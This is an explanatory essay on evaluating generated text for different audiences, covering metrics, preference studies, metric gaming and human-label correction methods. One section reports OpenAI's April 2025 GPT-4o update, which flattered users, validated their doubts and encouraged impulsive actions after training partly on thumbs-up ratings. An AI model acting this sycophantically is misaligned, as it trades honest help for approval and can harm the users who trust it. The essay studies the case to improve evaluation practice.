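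### Writing for an audience of one

Personalized writing is the extreme case of writing for an audience, since the target is one person's style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether metrics can detect that style. Each metric was used to pick which of two texts was closer to a sample of someone's writing, a task where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

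| The two texts to choose between | Best single metric |
|---|---|
| One by the same author, one by another author in a different genre | 96.1% |
| One by the same author, one by another author in the same genre | 80.7% |
| Two by a language model, one of them written with a sample of the author's style | 67.8% |

The last row is closest to a developer's problem, and the metrics did worst on it. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, scored best in every row, but in the last row its lead over BLEU, a simple count of shared word sequences, was small enough to be chance (67.8 against 63.1 percent). An expensive judge may therefore add little for this task.

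The metrics may not be the only reason for the low score. The test assumes that the model imitated the author successfully when it had a sample, and some of its attempts probably failed. Style is also hard for people to judge. In a small study by Jangra and colleagues, the annotators' agreement ratio was 0.641 on style and 0.779 on content.

In a later study, *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) asked native speakers of ten languages to rate texts that language models had rewritten in someone else's style. None of the 32 metrics correlated above 0.40 with the style ratings. The highest correlation for a more concrete fault, copying content from the style sample, was 0.76.

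Jangra and de Wynter then trained a model to predict the human ratings from each metric, and measured its success with

quality = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − Eₕ)

E is the prediction's average error, E₀ is the error from always guessing the mean rating, and Eₕ is the error of one rater trying to match the other two. If E were 0.7, E₀ were 1.0 and Eₕ were 0.4, the quality would be 0.5, or halfway between guessing the mean and doing as well as a human rater. For style, the best single metric reached 0.43 and a combination of all the metrics reached 0.78.

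This is encouraging for a profile with several metrics, but the training had to use people's ratings in every language because the meaning of a score could change from one language to another. LaBSE, a metric that compares the meanings of texts, correlated positively with style ratings in most of the languages but strongly negatively in Frisian and Japanese. A developer who applied one language's target range to another could push the texts in the wrong direction.

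### The case for asking each audience

Differences between audiences are a good reason not to pool votes, but they don't make the votes less useful. In the opening example, the developer could have learned everything by counting the mortgage holders' votes and the news readers' votes separately. If anything, asking each audience is more important when they disagree, because a developer can't assume that one group's answer holds for another.

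The main objection to running a separate preference study for each audience is its cost. Detecting a 55 percent preference takes 783 votes, so five audiences need 3,915. At one minute per comparison, those votes would cost about $1,120 with ordinary crowdworkers, and testing twenty versions would cost about $22,400. Target readers are also much harder to recruit than crowdworkers.

The fivefold increase can be avoided. The statistical model in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* gives each chat model an overall score plus an adjustment for each group. It keeps an adjustment close to zero unless the votes clearly support a larger one, so a small group's estimate draws partly on everyone else's votes. Fewer votes are therefore needed when audiences mostly agree. But when a small audience has very different needs, the model pulls that audience's estimate towards the majority's, which separate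 counts were meant to prevent.

With a profile, the developer can compare twenty versions against five sets of metric ranges without collecting any votes. But the developer still needs evidence to set the ranges. To set a limit on sentence length for language learners, for example, the developer could give them texts with the same content and vocabulary but averages of 6, 9 and 12 words per sentence, then ask comprehension questions. If the learners answered equally well at 6 and 9 words but worse at 12, the limit should be between 9 and 12.

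The study that sets these ranges has to cover each audience and each property that matters. The effort is worthwhile if the developer reuses the ranges for many versions of the system, but hard to justify for only one or two. Without such a study, a range is a guess, and outputs that always fall within it show only that the system matches the guess.

Even a well-tested range can be unsuitable for many readers in an audience. If readers with intellectual disabilities vary as widely in ability as Säuberli et al. suspected, a sentence length that suits the average reader may be too hard for some and needlessly simple for others.

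### When tailoring makes little difference

For general chat, knowing more about the reader seems to help surprisingly little. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chat models for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama, an openly available model, without knowing which was which. The table shows how each version's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, differed from the ordinary version's, and how often people preferred each version's opening response.

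| Version | Rating | Preferred opening response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0 | 22.0% |
| Trained on everyone's earlier votes | +4.33 | 28.5% |
| Trained on everyone's votes and adapted to the individual | +5.78 | 31.8% |
| Personal information in the prompt | −3.61 | 17.7% |

Adapting the model to the individual improved on training with pooled votes by only 1.46 points. This fits Chen, Zheng and Zhu's reanalysis of the original PRISM data, where personal information improved predictions by just 0.13 points.

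Adding personal information to the prompt made the responses less popular, largely because they were shorter. The first response averaged 262 characters with this prompt, compared with 306 from the ordinary model and 355 from the two trained versions. Kirk and colleagues used small models and did not optimize the prompts, so the result is weak evidence against personal prompts in current systems. The small benefit from individual training is more informative because that version learned from each person's actual choices.

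The same experiment tested whether a language model could stand in for the participants. GPT-4o played each person, based on their profile, and held its own conversations with the four versions. It ranked the versions in the same overall order as the people had. But it identified a person's favourite in a given conversation only 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69 percent of the time. GPT-4o was also strongly biased by position, choosing the first version in its list in 45 percent of cases and the last in 7 percent.

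Newer models may do better than GPT-4o. But simulated readers can reproduce the overall ranking and still fail to reproduce the differences between people, which a developer with several audiences needs to know. Before using simulated language learners, a developer should check that they reproduce a difference already found among real learners.

These results do not show that one version of a simplified text will suit everyone. Chat users write their own requests, so even an ordinary model responds to what they want to know and how they phrase it. They can also ask for a shorter answer or an explanation. Readers of a simplified news item usually get whatever version the developer chose, and if they don't know the word "inflation", a different tone won't help them.

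Differences between audiences should therefore be larger when readers differ in what they can understand or in what they need to do with the text. Säuberli et al. found a wide gap in comprehension between readers with and without intellectual disabilities. Rankings of the medical explanations also suggest that such differences matter. Three LLM judges ranked 14 sets of explanations, and the patients' version from Musicco and colleagues scored 6.27 for patients and −4.88 for data scientists on a Bradley-Terry scale where the average is 0.

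Those scores come from language models, which may exaggerate stereotypes of each audience. The survey of real readers had only five people per audience, and each saw only the version meant for them. The lay readers who stood in for patients found their version understandable (4.2 out of 5) but were neutral about trusting it (3.0), and they might have liked the clinicians' version just as much.

A developer needs relatively few votes to find out whether two audiences want opposite things. If 60 percent of one audience and 40 percent of the other prefer the detailed text, about 97 independent votes from each give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a gap between 55 and 50 percent with the same probability would take about 1,565 votes from each, but a gap that small would rarely justify maintaining two versions.

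## Deciding when to ask people and how to use their answers

Few teams can collect votes for every new prompt, even when 97 per audience would be enough. Asking people makes sense when their answers could change what the developer does next. If the metrics show that a new prompt has doubled the number of contradictions, the developer should fix the prompt first, because readers' preferences would hardly justify shipping it.

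### Signs that metrics are no longer enough

One warning sign is a profile that keeps improving while the texts seem no better to someone who reads them. Suppose readability rises from 0.60 to 0.75 over five versions. A colleague then reads 20 pairs of old and new outputs, without knowing which is which, and picks the new one 11 times. The new version would need 15 wins out of 20 for a significant result, so 11 wins doesn't rule out an improvement. But after such a large rise in the metric, it is a good reason to ask target readers.

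When two versions each lead on a different metric, the developer needs to ask readers which quality they would rather give up. The developer also needs to ask again when the audience changes, because the existing target ranges may not suit the new readers.

Another reason to ask people is that some errors are harmful. A simplified medicine leaflet that reverses a warning could injure someone, and an NLI model will miss some reversals. If experts check 100 randomly chosen texts and find no reversed facts, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 texts without an error. Experts will probably find more errors per hour by checking texts the model flags, but the developer has to leave texts chosen this way out of the estimate of how common errors are.

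A release is worth checking with human readers even when its profile looks good, because the profile covers only the faults somebody thought to measure. A developer who ships small changes every week can't run a full study each time, but could ask a few target readers to review a sample of the output.

### When a metric becomes the target

A developer who keeps choosing the version with the best score will favour anything that raises the score, whether or not it helps readers. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show how badly this can go wrong. They examine diffusion language models, which write by revising many words at once instead of adding one word after another. Calculating how probable such a model considers a given text is usually impractical. Researchers therefore measure the perplexity of its outputs under a second model, typically GPT-2, and treat a low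 value as good. This measure is called generative perplexity:

ln(generative perplexity) = [H(G) + D(G‖R)] / L

Here G is the system being tested, R is the scoring model and L is the length of the text. H(G) measures how varied the system's texts are, and D(G‖R) measures how far their distribution is from the scoring model's. A system can therefore get a better score by producing more plausible text or less varied text.

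Suppose the scoring model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to three one-word texts. A system that produces them in those proportions has a generative perplexity of 2.83. A system that always writes the most probable word gets 2, which counts as better.

Researchers usually report the entropy of the words within each text as well, since it falls when a text repeats itself. Franca and Tong got good scores on both measures with four generators that involve no training. One lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and then starts again, producing the same nonsense every time. The table compares it with real web text and two trained models. MAUVE measures similarity to real text, with a maximum of 1. The last two columns are ratings from pairwise comparisons, each on its own scale.

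| Source | Generative perplexity | Entropy within a text | MAUVE | LLM judge (Nemotron) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 | 2553 | 1555 |
| Plaid, a trained model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 | 2026 | 1594 |
| CoBit-M, a trained model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 | 1691 | 1459 |
| List of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 | 679 | Not tested |

The list beat all but one of the trained models on perplexity and had the highest entropy of all. On a second collection of shorter texts, a list of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, far better than real text's 56.9.

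Three of the four LLM judges placed all four nonsense generators below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, often rated both texts in a pair as poor, which produced so many ties that its ratings barely separated the nonsense from the trained models. Nine people made the 300 human comparisons, which covered 35-word openings from the trained models and real text but none from the nonsense generators. Each source had fewer than 50 comparisons, so the human ratings support only broad groupings.

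Generative perplexity ranked the 12 trained models about as well as the LLM judge, Nemotron. Its ranking has a correlation of 0.66 with people's, calculated from the published scores, compared with 0.67 for Nemotron's. A developer who validated perplexity only on ordinary systems like these would not have discovered that it failed on texts designed to score well.

This can happen without anyone cheating. When Franca and Tong gave CoBit-M and a model called ELF-B more steps to revise each text, both reached lower perplexity than real writing, but their outputs became less like it. CoBit-M's texts grew more similar to one another, and ELF-B repeated more words within each text. An engineer who tuned the number of steps by perplexity alone would have made both systems worse.

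A developer of text simplification systems can test a profile with deliberately useless systems. One copies the source, which should give full coverage and no contradictions. Another prints the same ten easy sentences for every source, which should score very well on readability. If any of these systems looks good on every metric, the profile needs repair. Franca and Tong likewise recommend checking that a new metric ranks naive generators last. These tests catch only crude failures, but they take almost no effort.

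### The GPT-4o update that users liked

People's votes can become a target too. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release:

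| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had measured well because a few people were uneasy about it. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

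OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The account gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

Even so, the user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault. OpenAI's trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which overlap with the feedback used in training. If users reward agreement in the moment, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the resulting model will do well in a trial based on their ratings. Ratings given straight after an answer also can't reflect harm that appears weeks later. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy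 in GPT‑4o*, in which the company admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

A fairly simple metric might have caught the problem. The developer could ask the model each question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to agree. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching related issues, but its release process included no such test. In this case, a profile with the right metric would have done better than a preference study.

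Still, the only warning came from a few experts who felt vaguely uncomfortable. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, introduce an optional early trial for some releases, and block launches on qualitative evidence even when user trials look good. But blocking a release over every complaint could hold back good updates, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. A smaller first step is to ask the testers which passages bothered them and then check how common the problem is.

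### Matching the question to the need

OpenAI's users said whether they liked the model, but another question mattered more. A developer should choose what to ask people to do based on the decision their responses have to support.

| What the developer needs to know | Task | Who should do it | Inflation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version appeals more | Choose between two texts | Target readers | Concise or detailed text? |
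| Whether readers understand | Answer questions, with a key based on the source | Target readers | "Do loans now cost more?" |
| Whether the text is accurate | Mark errors against the source | Experts or trained annotators | "Lowered" should be "raised" |
| What the profile leaves out | Comment freely | Target readers and people who work with them | "It talks to me like a child" |

Open comments are a good place to start, since they can show the developer what else to ask. If one reader in ten would notice and mention a fault, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 readers will mention it. The comments can't show how common the fault is, because readers may notice it without mentioning it. The developer can turn a recurring complaint into a specific question or a new metric.

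Error marking should come before any preference vote because it can rule out versions that shouldn't be in the vote. Comprehension questions are worth the extra effort when readers have to act on the text, and they work better than difficulty ratings for readers with intellectual disabilities. A preference vote is most useful at the end, between versions that are already accurate and understandable.

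Expert judgments are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which evaluates language models on executives' decisions, favours human evaluation for open-ended tasks but warns that a new group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that an organization gradually loses access to the original experts. A list of marked errors should stay useful longer than a set of scores, because anyone with the source can check whether a text has "lowered" where it should have "raised". The developer can include some old outputs in each new study to check whether the new raters score more strictly.

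### When more than one rating is reasonable

A rater could say that the detailed inflation text keeps the meaning of its source, because every fact is there, or that it doesn't, because it adds a definition. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) covers items like this, where the criteria allow several valid answers but raters in most studies have to pick one.

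Suppose 40 percent of raters consider only "yes" reasonable, 20 percent only "no", and 40 percent both. If those who accept both choose "no" three times out of four, the forced answers split 50 to 50:

share answering "yes" = 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.50

Yet 80 percent of raters consider "yes" reasonable. An LLM judge that answers "yes" would seem to disagree with half the raters, but only a fifth of them would reject its answer.

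Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable, rather than forcing them to pick one. Across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial language models, they found that validating judges against forced choices could lead to choosing a judge that performed up to 30 percent worse than the one their method selected. People and models often resolve ambiguous cases differently, so agreement with forced choices partly measures whether a judge breaks ties the way people do.

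*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the work, distinguishes this effect from careless errors and from real differences between raters. More careful raters would make fewer errors, but they would still have to break ties.

Sometimes a clearer question removes the ambiguity. "Does the text contradict the source?" and "Does it add anything that isn't in the source?" have more definite answers than "Does it keep the meaning?" For qualities such as condescension, no wording is likely to remove the ambiguity, so the developer should let raters select several answers or at least offer "both are reasonable" as an option.

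### Learning metrics from about 80 labels

Once people have answered, the developer can use their answers for more than a single decision. *AutoMetrics* describes a system that turns a small set of human labels, such as ratings or thumbs-up votes, into a weighted set of metrics. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the task description and some of the human feedback, then writes 17 LLM-judge metrics. Ten of them score a single criterion and five use a more detailed rubric.
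2. The system adds a library of 48 existing metrics and searches the combined set for the 30 most relevant to the task.
3. It calculates how well those metrics predict the human labels, keeps the best five and gives each a weight.
4. It writes a report with the weights, the correlations and a description of each metric.

For the third step, it uses partial least squares, a kind of regression that can handle many overlapping metrics and few labels. After rescaling the metrics so that they all have the same mean and spread, it looks for the weights w that maximize

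cov(Xw, y)², where the squares of the weights add up to 1

X contains the metric scores and y the human labels. With a single component, each weight is proportional to that metric's own correlation with the labels. If three metrics have correlations of 0.40, 0.30 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The system then fits one more number to convert the weighted sum into a predicted rating.

This simplicity keeps the weights fairly stable when there are few labels, but it means overlapping metrics, such as sentence length and readability, count more than once.

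The table shows Kendall's tau between the combined score and human judgments, with Qwen3-32B as the underlying language model. The last column shows the best of the other automatic methods.

| Task | AutoMetrics | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 0.382 | 0.272 |
| Travel plans | 0.365 | 0.353 |
| Chat helpfulness | 0.342 | 0.334 |
| Sentence simplification | 0.316 | 0.294 |
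| Code suggestions accepted by programmers | 0.145 | 0.138 |

If there are no ties, the score ranks between 57 and 69 percent of pairs the same way people do, depending on the task. On simplification, the difference between the score and an ordinary LLM judge given the original raters' instructions was within the margin of error. The score's main benefit on that task is its list of weighted criteria, which a developer can inspect and challenge.

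The results also depend on the language model. With GPT-4o-mini, the correlation for travel plans was −0.034, slightly worse than guessing. That task had only 37 training examples. In tests on three larger datasets, one of them for simplification, performance levelled off at about 80 labels and varied widely between runs with fewer. Metrics built with one model worked less well when another model ran them, so the developer should repeat the process after switching models.

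*AutoMetrics* includes two further tests of the metrics. For sensitivity, a language model deliberately makes outputs worse, and the test counts how often the score falls. It fell in 81.0 to 97.8 percent of cases, depending on the task, compared with 50 percent for random scores. For stability, outputs are reworded or reordered in ways that should preserve their quality:

stability = 1 − average absolute change in score

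The learned metrics were more stable than random scores on every dataset tested. The sensitivity figures count any drop in score, however small, so even 97.8 percent doesn't guarantee that a reversed fact would lower the score enough for anyone to notice.

One experiment provides some evidence that learned metrics can remain useful when a system is optimized for them. The researchers generated metrics from an airline assistant's attempts at 25 tasks, then used them to improve the assistant's instructions. On 25 other tasks, its success rate rose from 60 to 72 percent, compared with 68 percent when they optimized the instructions for actual success. That 4-point difference is well within the noise. The improvement over 60 percent is more convincing because the researchers measured actual task success, which was not the target.

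*AutoMetrics* can't correct faults in the labels. If OpenAI had trained it on users' thumbs-up ratings, it might well have learned to reward agreement with the user. Someone reading its report could have noticed a large positive weight on a criterion such as "supports the user's view", which is a good reason to read the report before using the score.

### Correcting a metric with human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses people's answers in a different way. It doesn't try to improve the metric. Instead, it combines a small number of human judgments with a large number of metric scores to estimate how much better one version is than another. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to machine translation. In a slightly rearranged form, their estimator is

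difference = mean(Y, labelled) + λ × [mean(F, unlabelled) − mean(F, labelled)]

For each source text, Y is the new version's human score minus the old version's, and F is the same difference in metric scores. "Labelled" texts have human scores, while "unlabelled" texts have only metric scores. The number λ controls how much the metric counts.

Suppose people mark both versions of 200 source texts from 0 to 100, and the metric scores those 200 and another 1,800.

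| Scores | New version minus old |
|---|---|
| People, 200 labelled texts | +4 |
| Metric, the same 200 texts | +6 |
| Metric, the other 1,800 texts | +5 |

According to the metric, the new version did slightly better on the labelled texts than on the rest, so the people probably saw a sample that happened to favour it. With λ = 0.5, the estimate becomes 4 + 0.5 × (5 − 6) = 3.5.

The correction doesn't require an accurate metric. If the metric always overstates the gain by three points, it does so in both groups, and subtracting one average from the other cancels the error. The correction works only if the developer chooses the labelled texts at random. If people label only the texts that looked suspicious, the two groups differ systematically and the estimate will be biased.

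The best value of λ is

λ = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(F)]

where L is the number of labelled texts and U the number of unlabelled ones. If the metric is unrelated to people's judgments, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human scores. If the metric runs backwards, λ is negative and the metric still helps.

The share of human judgments saved is

saving = U / (L + U) × r²

where r is the correlation between Y and F. In the example, if r is 0.4, the saving is 0.9 × 0.16, or about 14 percent. The 200 labelled texts are then as informative as about 234 would be without the metric. If the human differences have a standard deviation of 20, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 6.1. With the human scores alone, it would run from 1.2 to 6.8.

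The savings in real data are modest. On five sets of translations, the best metric for each would save between 9 and 19 percent of human judgments, averaged over pairs of systems. BLEU, a much simpler metric, would save about 1 percent or less on the four sets where its results can be compared directly. One reason the savings are modest is that metrics usually predict the difference between two outputs for the same source less well than the quality of each output. DETECT's correlation of 0.32 with experts' simplicity marks would imply a saving of about 10 percent at most, and probably less for differences between versions.

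Saving 15 percent of the votes hardly matters in an ordinary crowd study. With 783 votes at one minute each, it would cut the cost by about $34. The method is more attractive when the raters are hard to recruit, such as lawyers or readers with intellectual disabilities, because needing 15 percent fewer judgments could make a study possible with the people available.

Better judges may not change this as much as one would hope. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if an LLM judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can save more than half the human labels. Their experiments showed even smaller savings. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, used only about 50 percent of the usual human annotations and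 reached the same outcome as a fully human evaluation in 95 percent of cases. The two papers' savings aren't directly comparable, because reaching the same verdict is an easier test than estimating the difference equally precisely.

The method's main benefit is protection against false confidence. When Gao, Sicilia and Shi used only GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, their 95 percent intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. With the human correction, the intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time.

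This protection weakens when there are very few labels. In simulations with only 20 labels, the standard test falsely indicated a difference in up to 12.3 percent of cases instead of the intended 5 percent. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences to see what chance alone would produce, stayed close to 5 percent. The human answers must also be valid, because the method will reproduce any distortion that forced choices introduced.

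A developer can use both methods, with separate labels for each. The developer first collects the roughly 80 labels that *AutoMetrics* requires, and the resulting metrics can guide development for months. Before a release, the developer collects new labels on randomly chosen texts and uses them to correct the metric's estimate. Reusing the original 80 labels would probably understate the metric's errors on the other texts, because *AutoMetrics* chose its metrics and weights to fit the texts already labeled.
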